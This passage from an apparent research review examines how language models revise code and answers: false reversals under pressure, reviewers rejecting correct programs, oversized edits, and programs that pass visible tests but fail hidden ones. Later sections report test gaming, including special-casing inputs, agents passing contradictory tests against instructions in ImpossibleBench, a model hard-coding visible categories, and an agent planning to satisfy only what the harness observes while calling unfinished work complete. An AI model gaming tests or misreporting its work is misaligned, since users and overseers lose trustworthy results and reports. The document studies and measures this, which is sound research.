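Asking agents to reproduce the bug didn't help by itself. They did much better when the prompt also said that changing nothing was acceptable, but this also made them leave more broken code alone. Even with only the bug report, both models edited correct code more often than incorrect code. The incorrect code came from a different selection of issues, so the rates aren't perfectly comparable, but the decision to edit seems to have depended little on whether the code was correct.

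This experiment measured needless edits rather than damage. An edit to working code counted as a failure even if the program still worked afterwards.

Bui tried to make agents less suggestible without making them ignore real faults. Before reading a complaint, the agent wrote down its main claims, the evidence for each and its confidence. It consulted this record when deciding whether to keep, check or change its work. On one set of code patches, the record reduced the rate of false reversals by five Gemini models from between 8.9% and 28.4% to at most 0.2%. Writing the same record after reading the complaint helped very little, so the benefit came mostly from committing to an assessment beforehand.

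Telling an agent to be more stubborn reduced false reversals only by making it reject valid hints too. Bui reports that the record avoids this trade-off, but the results on difficult academic questions suggest that it doesn't always. With the record, Gemini 3.8 Flash's false reversals fell from 20.0% to 6.2%, but its final accuracy stayed at 58.8%, presumably because it kept more right answers but also missed more valid corrections.

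### Reviewers that reject correct programs

False complaints can also come from other models, which programmers increasingly use to review code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a written requirement with either a correct program or a buggy version of it. They asked for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a corrected program.

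Asking for more than a verdict led to more false rejections. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs when asked only for a verdict, and 73.2% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. In nearly half of all false rejections, the stated reason was that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example to support it. In another 14%, the review added a requirement that wasn't in the task.

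Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and found that the code meant to verify the original MBPP programs defined tests but never ran them. Some programs labeled correct had bugs, so a reviewer that found a bug in one was recorded as wrongly rejecting correct code. Farrag rechecked the programs with stronger tests, added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks, and later checked disputed programs against their written requirements.

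| Models and labels (% of correct programs rejected) | Verdict only | Verdict, explanation and fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original models, original labels | 41.9 | 60.7 |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9 | 20.3 |
| Newer models, labels from stronger tests | 10.6 | 16.0 |
| Newer models, labels after examining disputes | 3.7 | 5.9 |

The replication found an effect in the same direction as the original study. In every row, the longer prompt multiplied the false-rejection rate by roughly 1.4 to 1.6. But because the newer models already rejected few correct programs, the increase was only 2.2 percentage points with the most carefully checked labels, compared with 18.8 in the original study. The last row may be slightly too low, since Farrag looked for bugs mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected. Models, settings and system prompts all changed between the studies, so better models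 may not account for the whole improvement.

The longer prompt barely helped reviewers catch more bugs. With the most carefully checked labels, they accepted 1.0% of buggy programs when asked only for a verdict and 0.8% with the longer prompt. Its main benefit was that reviewers also produced a fix, and 93.1% of the fixes for buggy programs passed the tests.

Farrag also gave reviewers the results of running the examples in the requirement. This lowered false rejections by only 1.5 points using the labels from stronger tests, and by 0.4 points, which could be chance, after the disputes were settled. The models could probably work out many of these short examples without running them, so the results added little information.

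A coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra could run the HumanEval programs itself, but it rejected 26 of the 143 that passed the stronger tests. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews of correct and buggy programs. In 168 of those, it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix, which can't show whether the original had a fault.

### Edits that follow a false rejection

Farrag could extract 406 fixes from reviews that rejected programs that had passed the stronger tests. Of these fixes, 50 failed the tests and 21 didn't run, so 17.5% turned a passing program into a failing one. Excluding programs later found to have real bugs, the share was 28.9% (35 of 121, 95% confidence interval 14% to 44%). The remaining fixes may also have introduced bugs that the tests missed, because some tasks had only three test cases.

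Even so, applying every fix would have helped overall on programs like these. Reviewers falsely rejected 5.9% of correct programs, and 28.9% of the resulting edits broke the program, so about 1.7% of correct programs would have stopped working. About 92% of buggy programs would have started passing their tests. By the earlier formula for revising everything, accuracy would rise unless more than about 98% of the programs were already correct.

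That estimate depends on short functions whose bugs were mostly easy to find. On the much larger pieces of work that Cuadron and Gupta had models review, the stricter reviewers rejected about half of the correct implementations. At that rate, if most of the code is already right, even a small chance that an edit will break correct code could outweigh the benefit of the repairs.

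## Telling a genuine correction from a superficial edit

Suppose a Python function should add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, but its loop stops one number too early:

```python
def total_up_to(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        total += i
    return total
```

A visible test expects `total_up_to(4)` to return 10, and the function returns 6. A model might respond with any of these revisions:

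- *Renamed variables.* `total` becomes `result` and `i` becomes `number`.
- *Special case.* A new first line reads `if n == 4: return 10`.
- *Real fix.* `range(1, n)` becomes `range(1, n + 1)`.

| Revision | Tokens changed | Visible test, n = 4 | Hidden test, n = 10 | Right for every n from 0 up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renamed variables | 5 | fails | fails | no |
| Special case | 7 | passes | fails | no |
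| Real fix | 2 | passes | passes | yes |

The token count treats each name, number and symbol in the function body as one token. The number of tokens changed is a poor guide to quality here. The real fix changes the fewest, but a model could also replace the whole body with `return n * (n + 1) // 2`, which changes 16 tokens and is right for every *n*.

The visible test catches the renaming but not the special case, while the hidden test catches both. A hidden test with *n* = 0 would have caught neither, because the faulty function already gets that input right. Comparing behaviour on every input would show whether a correction is genuine, but no general method can decide whether two programs always behave the same way, so researchers have to sample inputs or reason about the code.

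*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) lists several ways an agent can pass a security benchmark without fixing the bug, such as special-casing the input that triggers the crash or disabling the affected feature. These patches look the same as real fixes on a leaderboard.

### How much models change to fix a small bug

To measure unnecessary editing, Zhu, Lim and Kan (*When Models Edit Too Much*, 2026) added small bugs to correct solutions to 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks. A program changed each solution in one or two places, for example by replacing `<` with `<=` or shifting the end of a loop by one. They kept a changed version only if it failed the original tests. Undoing the change always fixes the solution, and in half of the tasks this requires editing only one token.

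They define the distance $d$ between two programs as the number of tokens changed, divided by the length of the longer program. If $C$ is the faulty program, $G$ the known repair and $M$ the model's repair, the excess distance is

$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

In the example above, the real fix has an excess of 0 and the formula has an excess of 0.79. The other measure, added cognitive complexity, scores a repair's branches, loops and nesting relative to the known repair. The formula scores as slightly simpler than the known repair because it has no loop. Both measures apply only to repairs that pass the tests.

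Each model received either a plain request to fix the function or the same request with the words "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table shows six models in their reasoning modes.

| Model | Repaired, plain request (%) | Excess distance | Repaired, asked to keep code (%) | Excess distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2 | 0.07 | 93.0 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 0.10 | 87.8 | 0.05 |
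| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8 | 0.14 | 87.7 | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0 | 0.15 | 89.0 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3 | 0.30 | 83.3 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3 | 0.39 | 81.0 | 0.23 |

In one case, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 to fix an error that needed a one-line change. The added lines checked and converted the input in ways no test required.

Across all 50 combinations of model and settings, asking for a small change lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and reduced added complexity by 26.6%. The share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Part of that rise may come from the benchmark's design, since every bug in it has a tiny repair. The same request could easily hurt on bugs that require a redesign.

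A large excess usually means unnecessary editing. An annotator checked 100 passing repairs with large excesses and found that 79 contained edits that weren't needed to fix the bug, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear.

The extra edits can also change what a program does. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 530 repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. It found that about a third changed the program's outputs or side effects, even though every test still passed. One repair by GPT-5.5 itself fixed the planted faults in a function that recorded processor use, but wrote a single list at the end instead of one record per line. Any other program that read those records line by line could stop working. (Models agreed only moderately about when to apply this label, so the share is approximate.)

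Zhu and colleagues also trained a 4B Qwen model to make smaller repairs. When trained to imitate known repairs, the model fixed 93.2% of faults of the kinds in its training data, but only 45.8% of faults of new kinds. With reinforcement learning, it fixed 78.2% of faults of new kinds, with an average excess of 0.05. The reward was $0.1 - E$ for a repair that passed and −0.2 for one that failed. The formula for `total_up_to` would earn −0.69, much less than the −0.2 for a program that doesn't work. This incentive is reasonable when a tiny repair always exists, but bad for bugs in general.

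Access to test results doesn't seem to make repairs more precise. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports an experiment on programs with one to four planted single-line bugs, in which precision is roughly the share of a model's edits that were needed for the repair. When asked for minimal edits, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both passed the tests on about 76% of programs, but their precision was 39.7% and 71.8% respectively.

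Allowing more attempts and using agents that could run the tests raised the pass rate and recall, but not precision. Claude Code reached only about 50% precision, even with access to the tests and their error messages. These figures are somewhat low because the researchers had removed the programs that at least seven of nine models repaired perfectly.

The researchers estimate that only 1.85% of wrong repairs passed the tests, so most of the oversized repairs in this benchmark were probably genuine corrections that also changed unrelated code.

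### Patches for real faults

Superficial fixes seem more common in large systems, where one test covers only a small part of the program's behaviour. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, studied patches that a repair agent at Google wrote for faults such as uninitialised variables and data races. Engineers examined 115 patches that made the failing test pass, and eventually agreed that 71 were invalid.

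Patches could also be judged invalid for reasons other than failing to fix the fault. In a larger set of 504 passing patches, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each patch with a list of requirements for its bug and rejected 219. About 61% of these rejections were for breaking a requirement on matters such as style or memory management, sometimes in a patch that worked. About 27% were for missing the root cause, for example by silencing the error report. If Gemini's verdicts were right, roughly 12% of all passing patches missed the root cause.

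*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) found that some patches in a benchmark of operating-system kernel crashes stopped the crash but left related data or error handling in an inconsistent state. An agent could also genuinely fix the original crash and still fail the test, because the same input then triggered an older bug elsewhere.

### Reflection after the first answer

Models that reason at length often reach an answer, write something like "let me check" and carry on. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this extra reasoning achieves. They collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and used another model to mark every point where the reasoning reached an answer. They counted everything after the first answer as reflection.

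More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 90% figure is weak evidence against the checks, because a good check should usually confirm the first answer if that answer is usually right. The small gain in accuracy is better evidence, but even a small gain can include a useful number of corrections. For a model whose first answers are right 70% of the time, a gain of 3 points means correcting at least a tenth of its mistakes. The method also misses any error that a model catches before it first states an answer, and much of the benefit of long reasoning may come from catching those errors.

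Kang and colleagues then trained two smaller models on reasoning that stopped after either the first or the sixth time it reached the answer, using the same total number of tokens. The longer examples raised accuracy by 4.05 points over the shorter ones, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from reflection. Examples full of checking can apparently teach a model to solve problems without teaching it much self-correction. This complicates the link that Tsui drew between correction markers in training data and a smaller blind spot.

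Checks change so little partly because they often repeat the original reasoning. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined what the models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ did after reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five answers, but these had only formatting errors. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

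Chen and colleagues then took 62 wrong answers that the models had failed to correct. They cut off the reasoning after the first wrong answer and used instructions and examples to prompt the model to identify the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change its approach. The models corrected 43 of the 62.

This is a large improvement, but it is unclear how much of it came from deeper reflection. The researchers intervened only on answers they knew to be wrong, using the answer key to decide what to revise, as in the early studies that Huang and colleagues criticised. They also did not include a condition with a plain request to try again. Some of the 43 corrections would probably have happened with any second attempt.

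A newer model, MiniMax-M2, did somewhat better without the intervention. Checks of earlier work made up a larger share of its correct solutions than of its incorrect ones, which wasn't the case for DeepSeek-R1. But like the older models, it seldom identified the cause of a mistake. Easier problems may also leave more room for checks, in which case the checking might not be what made the solutions correct.

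### Making the same kind of mistake again

Mathematics problems usually have one right answer, so a revised answer is easy to score. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, instead chose a task with many acceptable answers but strict rules. Eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to supply trick questions suitable for a psychology test called the Cognitive Reflection Test. Its best-known question asks for the price of a ball if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

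A valid question needed a tempting wrong answer and only one right answer, and it couldn't copy a question already in the test. Three language models judged each question, and it failed if any of them rejected it. The model writing the questions then explained the failure, wrote itself advice and tried again. In a comparison condition, it just replaced the failed questions.

The average share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. Of the second attempts that failed, 85% failed in the same way as the first. These repeated failures made up about 60% of all second attempts.

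Some repetition would happen by chance, because a few kinds of failure were very common. When Weatherhead and colleagues shuffled the failures within each condition, 75% still matched. The models repeated their mistakes more often than expected by chance, but only by about 11 percentage points.

Retrying the failed questions without any reflection worked about as well as two of the three kinds of self-written advice. The third kind, a written explanation of the failure, did better overall, but the difference wasn't significant for six of the eight models. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the gain from revision comes from having another attempt.

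Sometimes a model mentioned a rule in its reasoning but didn't apply it. o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that double in area every day and wrongly wrote that it wasn't part of the test. After the riddle failed, the model submitted it again with the same justification.

The scores are uncertain because the model judges agreed only moderately with human graders (Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

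### Judging a patch without running it

A model that can't reliably revise its own work might still recognise a good revision. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested this with pairs of patches for the same bug. They call two patches equivalent if the project's tests give the same results for both. The model judging each pair could read the patches, the tests and the rest of the project's code, but couldn't run any of it.

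In one experiment, the judge compared 200 patches written by an agent with the official fixes. Half of the patches were correct.

| Method | Correct verdicts (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Text similarity | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one reply based on the bug report and patches | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, free to explore the code | 87.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, exploring with a structured template | 93.0 |

The template required the judge to state what each patch changed and trace every relevant test through the code before reaching a verdict. Without the template, letting the judge explore the code barely improved on a single reply. The 73% for text similarity is slightly inflated because Ugare and Chandra chose the cut-off that worked best on these same patches.

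On 170 harder pairs of patches, many of which looked alike but gave different results, the template raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8% but required nearly three times as many steps. In one pair, both patches shortened a year to two digits, and one of them called `format`, which is normally a built-in Python function. Without the template, the judge assumed the call used the built-in and called the patches equivalent. With the template, the judge traced the call and found that the project defined its own `format`, which would crash on a number.

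In about half of the remaining errors on the harder pairs, the judge missed a difference in how the patches ran. It also sometimes guessed what an outside library did from its function names, or noticed a real difference but dismissed it as irrelevant.

The experiment measures how well a model can predict test results, which isn't quite the same as recognising a genuine correction, because the tests may miss differences between programs. If the only test of `total_up_to` used *n* = 4, the special case and the real fix would count as equivalent, and the experiment would mark a judge wrong for calling them different.

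Shi and colleagues asked whether a patch that had already passed its test was valid. Even people found this difficult to judge. When three raters each wrote their own criteria, their agreement was low (a kappa of 0.31). New raters who shared a carefully written list of requirements reached a kappa of 0.66.

The list of requirements, drafted by a model and corrected by engineers, also made a large difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy. When the model had the official fix for comparison, it matched the engineers' final verdict on 69% of the 115 patches, only slightly better than the 62% it would have scored by rejecting everything. With the list, it matched on 78%, and on 87% of the 81 patches where all the engineers had agreed from the start. Most of its errors with the list were patches it should have rejected. It accepted 63 patches, including 22 that the engineers had rejected.

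Other researchers tell the judge what caused the fault. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning programs with planted bugs, Claude Opus 4.8 receives a record of which planted changes lowered the program's score and which were harmless decoys. It then judges separately whether a repair addresses the real cause and whether it is sound in principle. A repair that changes only decoys fails, even if the score recovers. This method separates genuine corrections from superficial ones directly, but it works only if someone already knows the cause.

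### Stronger agents and more convincing mistakes

Judges with less information may do worse as the patches they assess improve. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gave GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash a bug report and a patch, but not the rest of the code or an official fix. The patches came from 35 versions of one agent, most of which used different models, on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified.

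The judges accepted more failed patches from the more capable versions, even when Li compared patches for the same issue. Eight versions of a second agent showed the same pattern. The average rank correlation between solve rate and the judges' acceptance of failed patches was 0.94. In 8 of 60 comparisons between successive versions, a judge found an improvement that the test results couldn't establish.

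Perhaps a stronger model's wrong patches look more like right ones. Li also tested whether the agent's closing message about its work swayed judges, and found no significant effect.

Faulty tests may also explain part of the pattern. OpenAI's audits found that some SWE-bench tests reject correct patches, and a strong agent's failed patches probably include more correct ones than a weak agent's. A judge would be right to accept these patches, but Li's analysis would count that as an error. Li treats the test results as an imperfect reference, and human review of the patches is still to come.

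## Programs that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones

A program passes a test suite if it behaves correctly on the cases in the suite, even if it fails on others, as the special-case version of `total_up_to` does. Wrong programs have more chances to pass when a model can retry until the tests pass or work directly from the tests.

### Retrying until the tests pass

Suppose a model writes a right program with probability $p$, and the tests accept every right program but also a share $f$ of wrong ones. Each attempt then produces an accepted right program with probability $p$ and an accepted wrong one with probability $(1-p)f$. The share of accepted programs that are right is

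$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

The number of retries doesn't appear in the formula. Retrying makes it more likely that some program passes, but a program that passes on the tenth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one that passes on the first. (Lu and colleagues' calculation for models that check one another works the same way.)

If the visible tests accept every correct program and 10% of wrong ones ($f = 0.1$), about 53% of accepted programs are correct for a weaker model that writes a correct program 10% of the time ($p = 0.1$), and about 94% for a stronger model with $p = 0.6$. On a single attempt, the weaker model gets a correct program accepted on 10% of tasks and a wrong one on 9%. Allowing it up to ten attempts, stopping at the first accepted program, raises these figures to 46% and 42%. Even with unlimited attempts, it solves at most 53% of tasks, while the stronger model solves 60% in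 one attempt without tests. Better tests would help the weaker model much more than further attempts would. If the tests accepted only 1% of wrong programs, its limit would rise to 92%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) looked for this ceiling in real models in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, later renamed *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to accept programs, then ran the accepted programs on the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites. The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted programs failed the larger suite. Even with unlimited retries, several models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

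Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write more fragile programs. That may be true, but the formula predicts the same ranking even if every model's wrong programs pass the visible tests equally often, because weaker models write more wrong programs. Some of the failures are also debatable. For example, HumanEval doesn't always specify what a function should do with an empty list, and a program that reports an error there can count as wrong.

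The formula assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that a model is right 90% of the time on half the tasks and 1% of the time on the other half, still with $f = 0.1$. After one attempt, the tests have accepted a correct program on 45.5% of tasks and a wrong one on 5.5%. With unlimited attempts, these figures rise to 54% and 46%. The model solves most of the easy tasks on the first attempt, so the retries go mainly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is usually wrong.

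If wrong programs do any damage, it can be better to stop making attempts early. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a benefit of 1 to each accepted correct program and a penalty to each accepted wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even if computation was free. With a high enough penalty, making no attempts was best.

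### Removing the examples

Programming problems usually come with a few worked examples, which also serve as visible tests. Silva and Perera (2026), in *You Don't Need Public Tests to Generate Correct Code*, argue that these examples make models overconfident. They use the term "overconfidence gap" for programs that pass the examples but fail the hidden tests.

Silva and Perera compared two ways of revising a program. CodeSIM, an existing method, runs the program on the examples and accepts it if it passes. If it fails, the model traces a failing example step by step and attempts a repair. Their own method, DryRUN, removes the examples and never runs the program. The model refines a plan, writes the program, invents an input, works through the program on that input in writing, and revises. They tested both methods on 80 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, 37 of them hard, and averaged the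 figures over three runs.

| Method (% solved) | GPT-5 mini, all | GPT-5 mini, hard | Gemini 3 Flash, all | Gemini 3 Flash, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One program, with examples | 40.8 | 20.7 | 60.4 | 41.4 |
| One program, without examples | 46.3 | 27.9 | 62.9 | 41.4 |
| CodeSIM | 64.2 | 41.4 | 74.6 | 57.7 |
| DryRUN | 67.5 | 53.2 | 69.6 | 49.6 |

DryRUN and CodeSIM did about equally well overall, and DryRUN used 30% fewer tokens. On the hard problems, CodeSIM had the larger overconfidence gap with both models. Silva and Perera suggest that it accepted flawed programs because the examples were too easy. This fits the GPT-5 mini results, but with Gemini, CodeSIM solved more hard problems despite its larger gap. A method that revises programs until the examples pass will end up with more programs that pass them, both right and wrong, so a larger gap doesn't mean the examples did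 harm.

The small advantage of leaving out the examples is also hard to interpret, because when Silva and Perera removed them, they had a model add descriptions of the input and output formats. Most of DryRUN's gain came from planning. On the hard problems, writing and refining a plan raised GPT-5 mini's score from 27.9% to 48.6%, and the invented inputs added about one more point. The results show that good planning can make up for missing examples in these two models, but not that examples cause mistakes. A 7B Qwen model, which often failed to follow DryRUN's instructions, solved 6 of the 18 easy problems with DryRUN and 13 with CodeSIM.

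### Engineering tasks with hidden cases

The same gap appears in much longer work. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up database software or designing an electric aircraft, with 4 to 18 hours for each. The agents developed their solutions on provided cases, and the researchers scored the final work on hidden ones. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 was an estimate of the best attainable. On the 21 tasks where the researchers could apply the same scoring rule to both sets, the agents' work scored an average of 17.6 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones.

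Hidden cases may simply be harder, so Cole and colleagues divided the tasks by how the two sets were related.

| Provided cases | Tasks | Average gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawn in the same way as the hidden cases | 9 | 10.6 |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 8 | 23.8 |

Two tasks in the last row required a solution that worked on machines or regions absent from the provided data, and their gaps were 67 and 70 points. Without these two tasks, that row's average is 9.0 and the overall average is 12.3.

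The first row is the fairest comparison, since neither set should be much harder than the other. But more than 80% of its total gap comes from two software tasks. The gap was 54.3 points on compressing a record of database changes and 25.1 on speeding up a version of Python for small devices. It averaged 2.2 points on the other seven tasks. On the Python task, GPT-6.1 Sol had sped up individual practice programs rather than the part of the software that runs all programs.

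As another control, Cole and colleagues compared agents' designs for concrete buildings with the best-known designs, scoring both on the same visible and hidden sets. If the agents scored lower on the hidden set only because its buildings were harder, the best-known designs should drop by about the same amount. The agents' drop was 10.7 points larger (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 18.7), but about half of this difference was related to building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. That leaves roughly five points on this one task for overfitting and other causes.

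The provided cases were still useful for choosing between solutions. Picking whichever of eight attempts scored highest on them raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random choice, about half the gain from a perfect choice. On software tasks, this method achieved only a third of the possible gain. Of 896 software attempts, 134 passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones, and false acceptances like these limit how much retrying can help.

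The researchers gave agents another hour on two tasks, with either a plain request to improve the work or instructions to validate every change on the provided cases. The validating agents kept the original unchanged more often (18% of the time, compared with 3%), but their hidden scores were no better. In 80 of the 92 runs that ended with a worse hidden score, the score on the provided cases had held steady or risen.

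Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, had coding agents build or improve other agents. On five improvement tasks, the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool, so neither set should have been systematically harder. The improved agents gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. Gains would shrink somewhat even if no solution had been fitted to the visible cases, because the benchmark kept whichever version scored highest on them, and that score was probably partly due to luck. But the researchers also found such fitting in 14 of the 25 runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, used keywords to sort tasks into the visible categories and wrote instructions for each. This raised its score by 59.4 points on the visible cases and lowered it by 15.1 on the hidden ones.

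In eleven attempts to build a new agent, the final score on the visible cases was at least 90 out of 100, but the hidden scores averaged 9.9. This bigger drop is weaker evidence of overfitting because the builders saw only two cases, and the hidden ones were designed to cover requirements those two left out. Much of the loss may therefore come from unfinished work.

Visible cases are still useful, even though programs can fit to them. On the two tasks where Wang and colleagues varied the number of visible cases, providing two instead of none raised the score on hidden tests by 29 points on one and 34 on the other. Four cases were no better than two, though each figure comes from only three runs.

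### A demo that passes without the library

Hidden tests can also miss a failure if they check the wrong thing. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) asked coding agents to write a reusable software library and tested a demonstration program that was supposed to use it.

The agents received a working data table written in React, a framework for building web interfaces. They had to recreate it for Angular, another framework, as a library that other developers could use in their applications. A browser has to display such a table before anyone can test it, so the 222 tests clicked through a demo. The agents never saw the tests' code, but when they had access to the tests, they could run them and see each one's name and result.

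The researchers also inspected four parts of each library: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard. They looked for parts that were missing from the library, or that the demo had copied and never called. Each row of the table covers three runs.

| Agent and condition | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with a missing or unused part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no access to tests | 165–189 | 0 |
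| Claude Opus 4.7, tests with a warning | 222 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tests without the warning | 222 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, no access to tests | 148–173 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, tests with a warning | 161–222 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, tests without the warning | 221–222 | 3 |

The warning described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In every condition, the task was to produce reusable building blocks rather than a single demo.

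Access to the tests improved the table's behaviour. Agents without access left 33 to 74 behaviours wrong or missing, while 11 of the 12 runs with access passed 221 or 222 tests. In the twelfth, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests and passed 161. But in 7 of those 12 runs, the library wasn't what made the demo work. Of the 48 parts inspected across all 12 runs, 8 were missing from the library and 12 were present but unused. One GPT-5.5 run put everything into a single 1,758-line file and delivered no library.

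To confirm that a part of the library was unused, Ma and colleagues disabled it and reran the tests for it. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the resizing code disabled. In a Claude run that also had a perfect score, 12 of the 29 failed. More tests of the demo's behaviour wouldn't have revealed this difference, because the demo behaved correctly in both runs.

The study covers one task and two agents, so it can't show how common the problem is. The comparison with the runs that had no test access is also imperfect, because those agents built no demo. The researchers wrote one for each library afterwards, so an agent's demo couldn't have bypassed the library. Those libraries did contain all four parts, however, which wasn't true of three of the runs with test access. The warning may have helped Claude, but the prompts differed in several other ways. Claude's four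 runs with a perfect score and a fully used library show that an agent can satisfy both the tests and the request.

### Tests that contradict the request

In all these experiments, a correct solution would have passed the visible tests, but in *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) it would fail them. The researchers changed the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench so that they conflicted with the written description. In one version, a single expected result was wrong, and in the other, the tests required two incompatible results. The researchers instructed agents to follow the description, and to stop and report the problem if a test was faulty, so any agent that passed had followed the tests against its instructions.

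GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests expected one wrong result and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%. Passing contradictory tests is better evidence of gaming, because no straightforward program can do it, while an agent might reasonably take a single odd expectation for a detail that the description left out.

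More capable models generally passed more of these tasks, although the newer Claude models passed fewer than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Agents also passed them more often when the original task was easy.

Feedback made the problem slightly worse. When models could submit several times and see test results after each attempt, their average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their average pass rate on the tasks with incompatible tests rose from 33% to 38%. If an experiment counted only passes, both increases would look like benefits of feedback.

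The instructions had a much larger effect. On LiveCodeBench problems with incompatible tests, GPT-5's pass rate was 92% with a prompt to implement the description and pass all the tests, but 1% with a prompt to stop and explain any faulty test. On SWE-bench, giving agents a way to hand an impossible task to a human lowered the pass rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but lowered it much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate close to zero but worsened results on ordinary tasks.

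These models are from 2025, and newer ones rarely tried to exploit the scoring in OWE-Bench. Reviewers found attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%), and eight of those 38 earned any credit. The two figures measure different things, because the OWE-Bench tasks had legitimate solutions and the agents couldn't see the hidden cases, so the low rate doesn't show that the same models would refuse to satisfy a contradictory test. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks found that faulty tests are common enough in practice to matter.

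### Separating overfitting from gaming

An agent can unintentionally write code that works only on the visible cases. In one of Stroebl and colleagues' examples, a function that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also turned fractions into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they didn't expose the mistake. An agent is gaming the tests if it tries to pass them while knowing that the result isn't what the user asked for. The code fails the hidden tests in either case, so researchers need other evidence to distinguish gaming from an honest mistake.

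An agent's written plans are one source of evidence of whether it is gaming the tests. In one run in Ma and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" before it built its demo. Ma and colleagues think such statements suggest gaming, but they also note that agents described their libraries as complete when the code showed they weren't. An agent might make that claim to mislead the user, or because it hadn't noticed that the library was incomplete.

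A model's predictions of its own scores can also help distinguish unintentional overfitting from deliberate exploitation. Cole and colleagues had each model read the log of its own run and predict its scores. The models overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average and predicted a gap of only 5.5 points between provided and hidden cases. A model that had detected its narrow fit to the provided cases would presumably have predicted a larger drop, so this looks more like unintentional overfitting. The rarity of attempted exploits also supports this interpretation. However, the models made these predictions after the run and might have made different ones while working.

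Changing the instructions so that GPT-5 could hand impossible tasks to a human gives stronger evidence. This option should have made little difference if GPT-5 had simply misread the tasks. The drop from 54% to 9% suggests that it could often recognise the conflict and had continued anyway, though the offer may also have prompted it to look for one.

Reading the finished code can reveal gaming, as in an AgentSWE run that hard-coded its two visible examples, but it is less reliable on large projects. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to look for gaming in the records of runs that passed impossible tasks. The models identified 86% to 89% of cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In some of the missed cases, the agent gave a plausible technical reason for following the test, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

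## Gains on simple and on complex tasks

A task can be complex for a language model because the model rarely succeeds at it, because the required change is large, or because the solution takes many steps. These properties often occur together, but not always. One task in *Human Resource Machine*, a puzzle game about programming an office worker, is to multiply numbers by 40. The game has no multiplication instruction, so a program can double each number five times and add two of the results. The idea is simple but takes many steps. The generator defect in Patel and colleagues' study needed only one extra line, but all 11 models missed it.

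### Points gained and failures removed

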